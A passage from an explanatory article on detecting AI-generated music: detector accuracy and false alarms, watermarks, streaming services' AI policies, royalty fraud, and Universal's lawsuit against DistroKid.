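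The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training data. In earlier work that Dugelay and colleagues build on, Deezer researchers trained one design on several music collections and found the peaks in the same places each time. They then wrote a small detector that averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth part and classifies the track by the narrow peaks that remain. The detector was more than 99% accurate on unedited audio. Because different generators leave different peaks, Deezer's software can also identify which model made a track.

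Other detectors are neural networks trained on recordings labelled human or AI. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) explains why either kind may fail on a new generator. Learning to recognize the traces left by the generators in the training set is easier than learning what real music is like, so the detector may classify any track without those traces as human.

### How often detectors are wrong

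*MUSEBENCH* compares eleven detectors on music from ten generators. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI tracks a detector catches and the share of human tracks it clears, so guessing scores 50%. The five best detectors scored at least 99.5% on music from generators they had trained on. Two commercial products did much worse. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of the AI tracks, and Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71% of the human tracks as AI.

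**New generators.** In *MUSEBENCH*, the best networks often still scored above 95% on a generator left out of training. That may be optimistic, because some of the ten generators are closely related. MusicGen and MAGNeT, for instance, use the same neural compressor, so leaving out one still leaves the compressor's traces in the training data. Dugelay and colleagues tested SpecTTTra, a detector trained on older Suno and Udio songs. The published scores imply that it caught nearly every Suno v3.5 track but only about 23% of those from v5.

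**Edited audio.** Producers and video makers routinely edit sound, so a detector must handle edited tracks even when nobody is trying to fool it. In the *MUSEBENCH* tests, Deezer's published method missed 5% of generated tracks after the gentlest processing and 94% after the most disruptive. Dugelay and colleagues redesigned the method to withstand one common edit. The redesign caught about 98% of Suno v5 tracks with that edit, while the older method, trained on unedited audio, caught fewer than 1%. Another kind of edit still cut the redesign's detection rate to about 16%, although a different threshold might recover some of the loss.

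*MUSEBENCH* also tested the detectors for false alarms on 8,672 recordings uploaded before 2010, which can safely be assumed to be human-made. Deezer's published method correctly labelled 94.4% of them as human, the next two 80% and 76%, and the rest fewer than 60%. Deezer's method also missed many tracks from unfamiliar generators, so it may just lean towards labelling everything human.

Deezer claims much better results for the software it runs, which it says misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The chance that a flag is right also depends on the share of AI tracks in the batch. The table applies Deezer's claimed catch rate to a million tracks and compares its claimed false-alarm rate with the published method's 5.6% in the *MUSEBENCH* test.

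| One million tracks | AI tracks caught | Human tracks flagged at 0.01% | Share of flags that are wrong | Human tracks flagged at 5.6% | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uploads, half of them AI | 499,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 28,000 | 5% |
| Older catalogue, one in 1,000 AI | 998 | 100 | 9% | 56,000 | 98% |

A detector that works well on new uploads could therefore be useless for searching an old catalogue. Even at Deezer's claimed false-positive rate, 90,000 human uploads a day would produce up to nine false flags, or about 3,300 a year. Deezer tags whole albums, which it says reduces errors, but a mistake then affects every song on the album.

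### Fingerprints and watermarks

Audio fingerprinting can catch an upload that reuses a label's track, but a newly generated song matches nothing unless the generator's developer has registered it.

A watermark is an inaudible signal that the generator adds to its output and that matching software can read. Google adds one, called SynthID, to music from its Lyria models. A watermark is stronger evidence that a song was generated than decoder traces are, because the developer adds it on purpose. But not every developer adds one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that people made the song.

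### The services' rules

| Service | What the rule covers | Who identifies it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Deezer's software | Tag, no recommendations, removal in some cases |
| Spotify | Artist profiles with a realistic but invented AI identity | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | Badge, no recommendations by default |
| Apple Music | Tracks with a material portion made by AI | Label or distributor | Label for listeners, due in late 2026 |
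| YouTube | Realistic synthetic content and mass-produced videos | Uploader and YouTube | Label for the first, no advertising income for the second |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or largely by AI | Bandcamp and its users | Ban |

**Deezer** has tagged AI albums since June 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those unplayed for six months. In October it promised to add a setting before the end of the year that lets users remove fully generated tracks, and the artists behind them, from their search results. These rules make it more harmful to tag a human song as AI by mistake, because the song loses its recommendations and is then more likely to go six months without a play, after which Deezer could delete it.

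**Spotify** looks at the artist's public identity rather than the sound. In August 2026 it announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose name and pictures present a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. Artists can declare this themselves. Spotify also reviews profiles above a certain audience size, and those artists can appeal. It leaves AI Personas out of recommendations unless, for example, the listener follows one.

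This rule seems designed for acts like The Velvet Sundown, the invented band with a million monthly listeners. But the badge doesn't depend on how the music was made. A producer who releases fully generated tracks under a cartoon logo apparently wouldn't get one, while an invented singer might, even if people wrote and performed the songs.

**Apple Music** relies on labels and distributors to declare AI content. They must tag a track if AI made a "material portion" of it, and listeners will see a "Made With AI" label later in 2026, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. Distributors have little reason to declare AI use if their customers dislike the label. But Apple seems able to check. Its executives say more than a third of uploads are fully AI (The Next Web, 2026), and it has given the parties in the labels' case a list of tracks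 it identified as Suno's.

**YouTube** wrote its rules for video in general. Since 2024 it has asked uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content, and under its 2025 rules, mass-produced, repetitive videos earn no advertising income. It also lets record companies request the removal of AI imitations of their artists' voices.

Bandcamp has the strictest policy. It banned generated music in January 2026 and reserves the right to remove tracks it only suspects are generated. Fans buy music directly from artists there, so Bandcamp has no royalty pool to protect, and its ban is mostly about the kind of music it wants to sell. Tidal still carries AI songs but pays nothing for them, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

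**Chart compilers** also have different policies on AI-generated songs. Billboard let the AI acts Breaking Rust and Xania Monet chart in 2025, and it now uses Deezer's software to identify AI-generated tracks on its charts. Sweden's official chart excludes songs that are mainly AI-generated. In January 2026 it left out "Jag vet, du är inte min", a folk-pop song credited to Jacub, although it was a hit on Spotify in Sweden. The song's makers said AI had been one tool in a process that people controlled.

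### What generated tracks take from the pool

Suppose a service has €100 million to pay out in royalties and AI tracks get 2% of the streams. If the service pays for every stream, those tracks earn €2 million. If it finds that 85% of their streams are fraudulent and excludes those streams, then for every original 100 streams, 98.3 remain and 0.3 of them belong to AI tracks. The AI tracks then earn about €305,000, and all other tracks earn about €99.7 million instead of €98 million.

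Removing fake streams therefore recovers most of the money without any rule against AI music. Tidal's approach also recovers the remaining €305,000, but only by withholding payment for songs that people chose to play.

AI tracks also account for only part of streaming fraud. By Deezer's figures for 2025, 8% of all streams were fraudulent. AI tracks received 0.5% of streams, and 85% of those were fraudulent, so AI tracks made up about a twentieth of the fraud. If they received 3% of streams, the top of Deezer's current range, and the other figures stayed the same, their share would be about a third. Most fake plays apparently go to other music, unless many of the tracks receiving them are generated ones that Deezer's software missed.

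Generated songs are still useful to fraudsters because they supply a huge number of tracks cheaply. The law firm Venable (2026) sees the main risk in how that abundance "changes incentives". In the best-known prosecution, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, in September 2024 with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties since 2017. In an early calculation, he assumed 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, those 661,440 daily streams would earn about $1.2 million a year. He later pleaded guilty, and The Next Web puts the fraud at $8 million.

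Smith started years before Suno existed. Bots will play a song however bad it is, so a generator's price matters more to this kind of fraud than the quality of its songs. Labels telling listeners that a song is AI-generated don't stop the fraud either, because bots are playing the songs.

### Universal's suit against DistroKid

On 15 September 2026 Universal sued DistroKid in federal court in Delaware, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. The copyright claim covers sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's own recordings. Universal says DistroKid kept sending these to streaming services even after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. In the AI claim, Universal accuses DistroKid of deceptive trade practices, saying the company presents itself as an opponent of spam and fraud while flooding services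 with both.

Universal needs the second claim because a generated song that copies nothing doesn't infringe its copyrights, even if the song diverts royalties. Universal says the suit isn't about clearly labelled AI music. Its exhibits list 1,000 recordings. At the usual statutory rates, damages for that many would be between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful.

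DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 December. Boles reports its main arguments:

- Universal points to only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services hadn't flagged.
- Customers pay a flat fee, so DistroKid earns nothing extra when they upload more.
- Inflated stream counts would benefit Universal more than any distributor, because it holds roughly 35% of the market.
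- Universal's own distribution businesses, including CD Baby and FUGA, are open to the same objections.

The third argument is weak because extra streams don't enlarge a fixed royalty pool, so fake plays of other people's tracks shrink Universal's share. If Universal has 35 of every 100 streams and bots add two plays of someone else's songs, its share falls to 34.3%. It would gain only if bots played its own recordings.

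The flat-fee argument is better, though DistroKid still earns a fee from each extra customer. Universal also alleges that DistroKid tolerated unauthorised uploads to raise its own value, according to *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026). The private equity firm CVC agreed in July to buy a majority stake in DistroKid for a reported $2 billion. The court may not consider the five-instances argument yet, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Universal's response is due on 15 January 2027.

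In a similar case, Universal and two other companies sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million in 2024, then settled in April 2026 without a ruling. Universal and Sony also want a court to make DistroKid disclose the scale of its AI uploads, according to Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*. Despite the headline, they filed a motion for evidence in the song-generator cases, not a new lawsuit.

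### Musicians who use AI as a tool

*DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that within a month of Universal's suit, DistroKid was removing tracks aggressively, and some independent artists said it had removed theirs unfairly. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asks how many of the removed tracks weren't AI-generated. A distributor facing damages of up to $150,000 a recording has much more to lose by keeping an infringing track than by deleting a legitimate one, especially when the customer pays a small flat fee.

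Even a perfect detector would not settle how to classify songs made partly by people and partly by AI. If a songwriter writes the words and melody and has Suno perform them, software that looks for decoder traces would probably classify the track as fully generated, because every sound comes from a decoder. In copyright terms, though, a person wrote the song. Someone else might generate a backing track from a one-sentence prompt and sing over it, and that recording would contain a human voice. Deezer's "fully AI-generated" category describes the sound of a track better than the work that went into it.

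Detectors also vary in how well they catch tracks that combine human and generated music. *MUSEBENCH* used MusicGen to remix human recordings, following suggestions from professional musicians, and tested which detectors flagged the results. The best network flagged all the remixes, while Deezer's published method missed 37%. On a service that penalised partial use, two musicians who worked the same way could be treated differently.

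Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, warn that wrongly labeling a human-made track as AI-generated can do "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They want services to treat detection scores as one signal for human reviewers and to tell musicians which kinds of AI use a detector flags. Spotify's reviewers and appeals come closer to these recommendations than Deezer's published rules do, but Spotify only has to decide whether an artist is a real person, which is much easier than deciding how much of a song a person made.

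To learn how much of a track AI made, Spotify uses voluntary AI Credits. Artists can disclose whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production, and Spotify receives tens of thousands of these credits a day. The credits distinguish a singer who used AI for mixing from someone who generated the whole track. Unlike the AI Persona badge, they don't lead to a loss of recommendations, so musicians have less reason to hide their use of AI. But people who upload generated songs in bulk have no reason to fill in the credits, so a service still needs detection to find them.
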